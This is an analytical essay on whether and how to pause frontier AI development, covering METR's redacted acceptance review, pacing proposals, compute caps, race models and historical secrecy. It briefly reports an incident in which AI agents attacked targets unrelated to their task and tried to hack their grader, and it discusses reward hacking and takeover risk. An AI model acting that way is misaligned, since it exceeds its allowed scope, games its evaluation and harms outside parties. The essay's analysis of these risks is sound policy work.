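When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the result also may not carry over to messier work that is hard to grade.

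METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than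 would be ideal.

The missing detail on bottlenecks matters most for anyone deciding how urgent a halt is. If a shortage of computing or data will soon slow progress, a company has more time to do safety work than the recent trend suggests. METR found no such obstacle, but outsiders can't examine most of the reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as one of the report's central conclusions and regrets the redactions. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

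Anthropic's right to redact is an example of the veto that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Anthropic could block any piece of evidence, so we should expect it to publish too little even if its staff meant well. METR had some protection, because it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also kept control of its conclusions. These terms were an improvement on those for the summary METR (2026) wrote in September for Claude Mythos 5.1's system card. Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR signed off on the final text.

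There were other limits besides redaction. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped outsiders judge whether the company was following Amodei's call for pacing. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR warned that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which is a good reason for governments to guarantee such access by law.

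The published part was still enough for Cotra (2026) to judge, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and its separate review found that the public version understated the acceleration. The public would have had little chance of learning this if no outsider had read the private version.

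### Sharing safety methods but not capability methods

A company could publish its safety techniques and its evidence about risk while withholding the methods that make its models more capable. This would help rivals make their models safer and give lawmakers some of the information they need to intervene. OpenAI published a safety technique when it described its monitoring system. For findings too sensitive to publish, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its member companies to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. The full agreement isn't public, so it is hard to judge how much they share.

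But safety methods and capability methods overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to align AI with human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought the industry money and new competitors. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that the research had still done more good than harm. Work on supervising models more capable than their supervisors has the same problem, because better supervision also produces better training data.

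Evidence about risk can reveal just as much to rivals. An estimate of algorithmic progress that helps a regulator see how soon a model may become dangerous also helps a rival see which research is working. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they covered. Companies also disagree about what to keep secret. OpenAI, for example, chose to publish its pretraining losses even though this helped competitors.

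Sometimes a company can publish a conclusion without the figures behind it, or give a range instead of an exact number. It can also show the evidence privately to someone with no AI project of their own. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, sought this kind of access for the committee on 27 November 2026, when he asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report.

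On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to release the redacted information, writing that it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The letter gives both a commercial and a safety reason for the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one counted.

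Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons not to publish the report don't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. This is a good answer to the worry about rivals if the committee can keep the report secret, though each extra reader adds some risk. If eleven people each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report on its premises, as METR's staff did with the underlying data.

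## The case for stopping before the strong result exists

Some people think the time to decide on a halt is before a company trains a model, because until then nobody can steal the model, the company can't use it for research, and nobody's income depends on it. At that stage, the company would only have to cancel a plan. These people want to stop the research that would lead to the next strong result, though most of their proposals would leave existing models in use.

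### Why a finished model is harder to stop

Paul Christiano called for a pause in November 2026, speaking as a private citizen although he had recently joined OpenAI's board. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if companies went at full speed.

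Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. He thinks that if a company builds very powerful AI and then delays using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that somebody will steal the AI or the techniques behind it. The company might then feel unable to slow down even if its models were going wrong, because China would have the same AI. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about leaks, but Christiano's remedy is to delay the result until the company can protect it.

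Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises the alternative of developing models until outside auditors reject a safety case. Even a perfect test of whether a model was safe to deploy would not cover the risk of the model being stolen. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also expects auditors to approve models that they shouldn't, because there would be strong pressure to continue and nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe.

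Timing also affects whether other companies and governments believe a promise to halt. Pausing now requires a sacrifice, so it shows that a company is serious, whereas promising to stop once things become dangerous is easy. A pause that begins with little warning may leave too little time to negotiate with other countries. Westover concedes one argument for waiting, that slightly better AI might help companies secure their systems. An early pause would leave them with weaker defences for longer, but they would also have less worth stealing.

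Lifland wants the US to pause AI research, which would show China that it was serious, and then seek an international deal. The deal could follow the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would pace development across countries, or MIRI's Plan S, which would prohibit superintelligence until it could be built safely, possibly for decades. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Westover supports the same fallback but calls the effort to slow China sabotage. Sabotage could start a dangerous conflict, so the plan is less cautious than the word "pause" suggests.

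The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants AI companies to stop, regardless of what their rivals do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h, which would still be deadly, but changed the figure to 85 after Amodei's second essay. He calculates that if there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, a 14-day wait at each one would add up to 84 days. The fog comparison works if nobody can tell how close the danger is. Someone who thinks that tests give useful warning has more reason to slow down first and stop later.

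### Whether a company should stop alone

The blogger Scott Alexander opposes Häggström's position, which he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. But he thinks a general pause probably won't happen. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument that, without one, much of humanity's chance of survival depends on careful companies being in the lead, and they won't be if they have stopped.

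Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point but doubts that moderate calls to stop do much harm to the careful companies' chances. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more basic objection. He argues that if careful companies widen their lead now and make the AI safe at the end, they are doing the same thing as people who openly want to win the race. Each side in a conflict tends to think it is the good one, so he prefers rules that would still work well if everybody followed them.

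Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which one company would announce that it had stopped training stronger models and move its staff to alignment and product work. If the others didn't follow, it would resume. This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company would give up only part of its lead. But that lead may be just a few months. The company would also have only ambiguous evidence about whether rivals were responding, and Irving admits that companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

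### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A law would spare companies from having to stop alone, at least within one country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they count an AI system as superintelligent if it meets either of these tests:

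- Its abilities match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it so that they would.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", usually forced dissolution.

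The permanent ban would be hard to apply before training, because developers can't be sure what a model can do until they have built it. The temporary pause is therefore the part most likely to prevent a strong result. The word "match" also makes the ban very broad. Models already do expert work in mathematics and programming, so a court might decide that some count as superintelligent.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026, Associated Press) reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Most worried employees may not want a ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI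 Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories of the employees' open letter on pacing, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei agrees with much of what these critics say about the danger. The September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The other is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

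Amodei proposes a three-step plan for pacing. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, in a passage that Lifland quotes, he went further than his June proposal on testing and wanted governments to be able to block frontier training and internal deployment as well as public releases. A government with that power could stop a model before it existed, so he objects to a general stop but not to every halt before training.

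His main strategic reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that the US could slow down without losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many AI researchers and experiments a country can run. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) adds that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal.

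Amodei seems to accept part of this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him as writing that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He and Lifland still disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, and so would require a deal with China.

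Such a deal would be hard to enforce. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that governments can monitor computing power much more easily than research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, a country can do more with whatever chips it has hidden. An agreement gets harder if it goes beyond a halt and lets countries approve new models together, since they might have to share secret methods to judge a model's safety. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, still favours "building the brakes", so that governments could stop development if the evidence got worse.

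Amodei's second reason is that stopping would sacrifice large benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, so if safe advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about six million more deaths. But if the delay also cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about eight million of the eight billion people alive, on average. Amodei's argument is therefore a good one against a pause that does almost nothing for safety or lasts for a very long time.

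wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a very long one. On this view, AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and a pause would probably scare investors away and bring an "AI winter". Never building superintelligence would then be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put it out in case they can never get warm again. Grace seems right that people would want to restart. But they might have to do so with less money and a smaller lead, which is partly why Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls halting and resuming later from a worse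 position a blunder.

Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Christiano thinks that no single current approach to alignment is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to want someone else to judge when the company should stop, even if Amodei is right about safety.

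### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Amodei supports slowing down now but thinks the pause proposed by campaigners in 2023 made little sense, because safety researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or do much deception or hacking. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Other opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that alignment researchers learn by trying an idea on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would have left them testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4.

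The Hugging Face incident is probably the best example for this side. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and attacked their own grader, which no 2023 model could have done. Researchers then could have imagined this behaviour, but they couldn't have measured how often it happened or tested a remedy.

In another version of the argument, strong models do the safety research themselves. Carlsmith thinks this matters a great deal because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. Christiano says the current hope is that AI will work out how to control superintelligence while AI research is rapidly accelerating. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". The plans also require people to trust a model's safety work before they know how to check whether the model is trustworthy.

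Critics reply that the same reasoning can justify building every new model. By that reasoning, GPT-4 was too weak to learn from, its successors were more informative, and the next model will be more informative still. Buterin's complaint about racing now and making the AI safe later also applies, because safety work is always put off until after one more advance.

The best example for advocates of stopping early is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an important alignment method that researchers developed on very weak systems. Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei, tested it in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and companies later used it to make language models follow instructions.

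The history of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, supports both sides. Amodei co-wrote a paper describing the problem in 2016, long before any model could hack a grader over the internet. Ten years later companies still haven't solved it. The history alone doesn't show whether progress required stronger models or companies were putting most of their effort into capability.

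Amodei also calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment. If that is true, safety researchers already have plenty to study and don't need the next model yet. His objection to a pause was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now.

Researchers could test part of this dispute with existing models. They could give one team a model from 2024 and a similar team a model from 2026, ask both to develop safety methods, and try those methods on a newer model that neither team had seen. If the second team's methods worked much better, that would support Amodei. If both sets of methods worked about equally well, companies would have less reason to build stronger models for the sake of safety research. A pause would provide further evidence by showing whether researchers ran out of useful work on existing models.

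It would also help if companies said in advance how capable a model must be for safety research, and what they would need to learn from that research before going further. The critics would be wrong about a company that reached that level and stopped to do the research, but probably right about one that kept raising the level.

### Moving computing power away from capability research

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project propose a middle course between pacing and stopping. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let companies keep all their chips but limit how much of that computing goes into making AI more capable. It would work as follows:

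1. A company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long.
2. It classifies each job as capability work or something else. Any job that improves capability counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety.
3. It publishes the share of computing that goes to each use, and an independent auditor checks the figures.
4. It keeps capability work below a cap, for which Larsen and Dean suggest 15%.

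In their made-up example, the share of a company's computing power used for capability research falls from 64% to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other non-capability research rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed computing power would therefore earn money, which should make the cap easier for a company to accept than a halt.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on AI R&D compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability as AI automates AI research) by a year. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean favour combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has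 more effect in the long run.

A year probably isn't enough. Larsen and Dean themselves think it would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting, such as Plan A or Plan S. They also say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. One weakness is that the cap is a percentage. If a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 15%, but its total computing doubles every year, then after about two years it will be using as much computing for capability research as before the cap.

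Companies might also cheat, for example by disguising capability work. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Other forms of pacing would face the same difficulty. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade a waiting period by using the new model on unmonitored chips.

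An economic model by Li Gan of Texas A&M University raises doubts about taking computing for safety research from capability research at all, rather than only from customers (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, using customers' computing for safety research early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point.

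This result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions that safety research reliably produces knowledge that lowers the risk, and that a regulator limits how long any new capability can be delayed. The model is therefore of little use for judging a pause of many years, or a world in which extra safety research doesn't work.

The size of the cap determines how close the scheme comes to a pause. Westover suggests a cap of either zero or 10% of the computing that companies have at the end of 2026. The 10% cap would be a fixed amount, so it would not grow as companies bought more chips. A cap of zero would stop all capability research. The audits could then show rivals and foreign governments that a company had halted, so they would not have to take it on trust.

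## Does publicising a strong result speed up rivals?

Much of the disagreement about early release, secrecy and unilateral pauses is about how rivals react to a strong result. News of the result could help them by showing how to reproduce it, or just that it is possible. It could also alarm them into spending more or skipping safety checks to catch up. A company that expects this may hurry too, which would make halting harder.

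### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple game-theory model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

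The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s*, and the rival values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Letting the leader win is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. The rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it. It has no reason to overtake if *s*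 − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

At full enmity, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins equals its lead. With a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 0.4. If the leader publishes something that lets its rival close half the gap, the lead falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.7. The leader still wins, but only by taking fewer precautions. Lower enmity can offset the smaller lead, because the highest winning safety level is the lead divided by the enmity. If the publication also built enough trust to halve the enmity, that level would be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the risk would return to 0.4.

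Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can raise the risk even if nobody's capability changes. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
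| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A high µ means that capability decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. Ignorance is always safest in the model, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. But the paper points out that when enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself, as in the right-hand column.

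These figures are averages, and the effect of any one announcement depends on the size of the lead. With full enmity and µ = 2, a leader with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it knows only its own capability. If everyone then learns that the rival is at 0.2, the leader chooses full safety, and the risk falls from 0.4 to zero. If the rival turns out to be at 1.0, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the risk doubles to 0.8. So in this model, news of a large lead lowers the risk and news of a close race raises it. Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests a close race.

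The model assumes that only the first AI matters, that all teams feel the same enmity and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. It also assumes that capabilities stay fixed, so no team learns a technique from another's announcement or raises money because of it. The teams can't agree to stop, and there is no government to stop them. People who want early publicity so that lawmakers can intervene could fairly object that the model omits the main benefit of publicity.

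Publicity may also attract new competitors, which increases the risk in the model when capabilities are public. At full enmity and µ = 1, the risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

### What a company can do with a lead

Bostrom developed the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A project that is ahead can use some of its lead to be cautious, for example by pausing to test its AI or by adopting a safety method that makes the AI less capable. If it publishes its science or source code, competitors catch up, and it may no longer be able to win the race if it uses any safety method that takes time or reduces performance.

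Suppose the leading project is nine months ahead of its closest rival and needs six months to make its AI safe. It can finish the safety work before the rival catches up. But if it publishes a method that saves the rival five months of work, its lead falls to four months, and the rival will catch up two months before the safety work is done.

Bostrom expects openness in AI development to be mostly good for society in the short term, because more people get the benefits of AI sooner. In the long term, he thinks openness about safety techniques and a project's goals is probably good too, but he worries more about openness on source code, science and possibly capabilities. Announcing a strong result without the method is openness about capabilities, the kind he is least sure about.

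A lead helps safety only if the company uses it to be more careful. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. A company could equally use a nine-month lead to win customers or get further ahead, in which case publishing would do little to reduce caution. The effect also depends on how soon rivals would have found the method anyway. If they were a month away, publishing it would save them at most a month.

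### Secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists faced a similar choice just before the Second World War. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, and perhaps power a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and raised the possibility of keeping such results out of the journals.

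Szilard and Enrico Fermi, running separate experiments at Columbia University, soon found that fission releases extra neutrons. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to hold back publication. But Joliot-Curie's team had already published a similar finding in March, and in April it rejected a proposal from Szilard's allies for a general delay, replying that the idea was reasonable but too late because the American press already knew of related work. The Americans then gave up and published their own results on 15 April, a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse. A week later the French team reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (later measurements were nearer 2.5).

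Governments heard about the French *Nature* paper almost at once. Two days after it appeared, the chemist Paul Harteck and his colleague Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry about a possible uranium explosive. Other German physicists alerted the education ministry, and in Britain George Thomson asked the government for uranium. The timing suggests that the paper helped to start official interest in both countries. That interest would probably have come soon anyway, since Hahn and Strassmann's discovery was public and any good laboratory could count the neutrons. Three groups had done so within about two months.

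The embargo that Szilard wanted began in 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged for American journals to send him papers on uranium before printing them. Authors cooperated voluntarily, and the journals recorded when each paper had arrived so that its authors could get credit after the war. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson still published an important paper, which reported their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. British physicists protested that this would help Germany.

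Secrecy may have worked best for a dull technical measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 the Columbia group found that very pure graphite was suitable, and Szilard again had to persuade Fermi not to publish. The following January Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project chose heavy water instead, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway.

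If Fermi had published, Bothe might have looked for the error in his own measurement. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told the army that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and the army apparently judged purer graphite too expensive. So the secrecy probably hindered the German project, though it is hard to say how much. Keeping the graphite result secret seems to have mattered more than silence about neutrons could have, because the graphite measurement was easy to get wrong and a rival who got it wrong had no obvious reason to try again. Secrecy might matter in the same way for a training method that works only when its users get some detail right.

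Withholding results can also alert rivals. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov visited a library in Voronezh to see how colleagues abroad had responded to a fission discovery he had helped to make. He found no response, and almost nothing about fission from the leading American and British physicists, who had been publishing on it regularly. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the subject, so his letter wasn't the only reason the Soviet project began later that year.

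The missing papers were revealing because many researchers had been publishing on the subject and then suddenly stopped. AI companies already publish little about how they train their best models, so an outsider would learn less from one more unpublished method. But if a company that regularly announced results in some field suddenly stopped, its rivals might well conclude, as Flerov did, that the work had become secret.

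### Claude, ChatGPT and Google

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it chose to use the model for safety research first. It said it generally didn't publish capability work, to avoid speeding up progress, and wanted to be careful even about demonstrating frontier capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

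Claude seems to have sped up a rival even though Anthropic held it back. The journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, a rumour about an unreleased model contributed to the kind of release that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch. Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022. The company announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and let some of the public use it from 21 March. In April, it merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind.

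There is good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of this. Google had demonstrated its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from general use. It reversed that policy within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. GPT-3 had drawn a weaker response from rivals in 2020, although OpenAI published a detailed paper on it and sold developers access. According to Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, responded to GPT-3 by urging colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT. Researchers at Meta also asked for more resources and didn't get them. A researcher told Hao that companies and investors in China began to fund very large models with enthusiasm only after ChatGPT.

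ChatGPT prompted a much stronger reaction from rival executives than GPT-3 did, although GPT-3 gave rivals more technical information. ChatGPT used a model from a family already available to developers, and OpenAI had publicly described the training method months earlier. Only the proof that ordinary people wanted a chatbot was new. This suggests that a successful product can speed up rivals more than a scientific paper can, at least when they already have the skills and need only a reason to spend money.

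The evidence is weaker on how much ChatGPT sped up AI as a whole. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the launch, Google had been building large language models for years, and the start-up Character.AI had released its own chatbot in September 2022. One of these products would probably have become popular eventually. By holding Claude back, Anthropic could have delayed the rush by about eight months at most, from the spring to November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and only if an early Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

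### Mathematical results from unreleased models

In autumn 2026, AI companies publicised mathematical proofs but withheld the models that found them. On 8 September, OpenAI announced the first of these, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", predicting infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for one agent.

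Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It came with about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, in Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), credits the argument to an internal model.

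Rivals learn little more from a proof alone than that the ability is within reach. But the figures for Navier–Stokes also suggest the approach of running thousands of agents in parallel. Outsiders can sometimes work out more by combining announcements. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) used the labels on a chart that OpenAI published in November to guess that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shared its pretraining, had solved Navier–Stokes.

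Competitors pay attention to strong results. 虎嗅网 reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the Riemann proof as his example when he wrote that superintelligence was coming. Meta was already building frontier models as fast as it could afford to, so his comment isn't evidence that it sped up.

The argument over credit for Navier–Stokes is better evidence of a pressure to publish first. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's.

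If Buckmaster is right, news of unfinished work was enough to make a rival pursue the same result. OpenAI's account is that two groups were close and the first to publish got most of the attention. Either way, the next group with a nearly finished proof has a reason not to wait to publish. The dispute doesn't show that either group cut corners on safety.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the companies were harming the subject by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. The incentive they describe also matters for safety. A team can check a proof by computer before publishing it, so rushing need not lead to a wrong proof. But a company that wants to be first has a reason to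 run thousands of copies of a new model before it has finished testing the model.

Recording the date of a result, as journals did when papers arrived during the war, might give a company less reason to rush out an announcement to secure the credit. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of a proof, as Anthropic did with descriptions of software flaws, and reveal the proof later. This would not settle an argument like Buckmaster's, because a hash shows that somebody had an idea by a certain date but not where the idea came from.

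### OpenAI's pretraining data

OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses on 22 November is unusual because the company publicly weighed how much this would help rivals. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration", and concluded that the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh the competitive disadvantage. Companies would find it hard to negotiate a common limit on perplexity without knowing each other's losses, so one of them had to publish first.

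The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an internal one. OpenAI measured how well each model predicted code from the company's codebase that had been kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76 on this measure.

The most useful information for rivals may have been that investing in pretraining still produces better models. For about two years the industry had focused on reinforcement learning, and many people thought pretraining had reached its limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that it hadn't. A company deciding how to spend its next billion dollars on computing could act on that without knowing any of OpenAI's methods.

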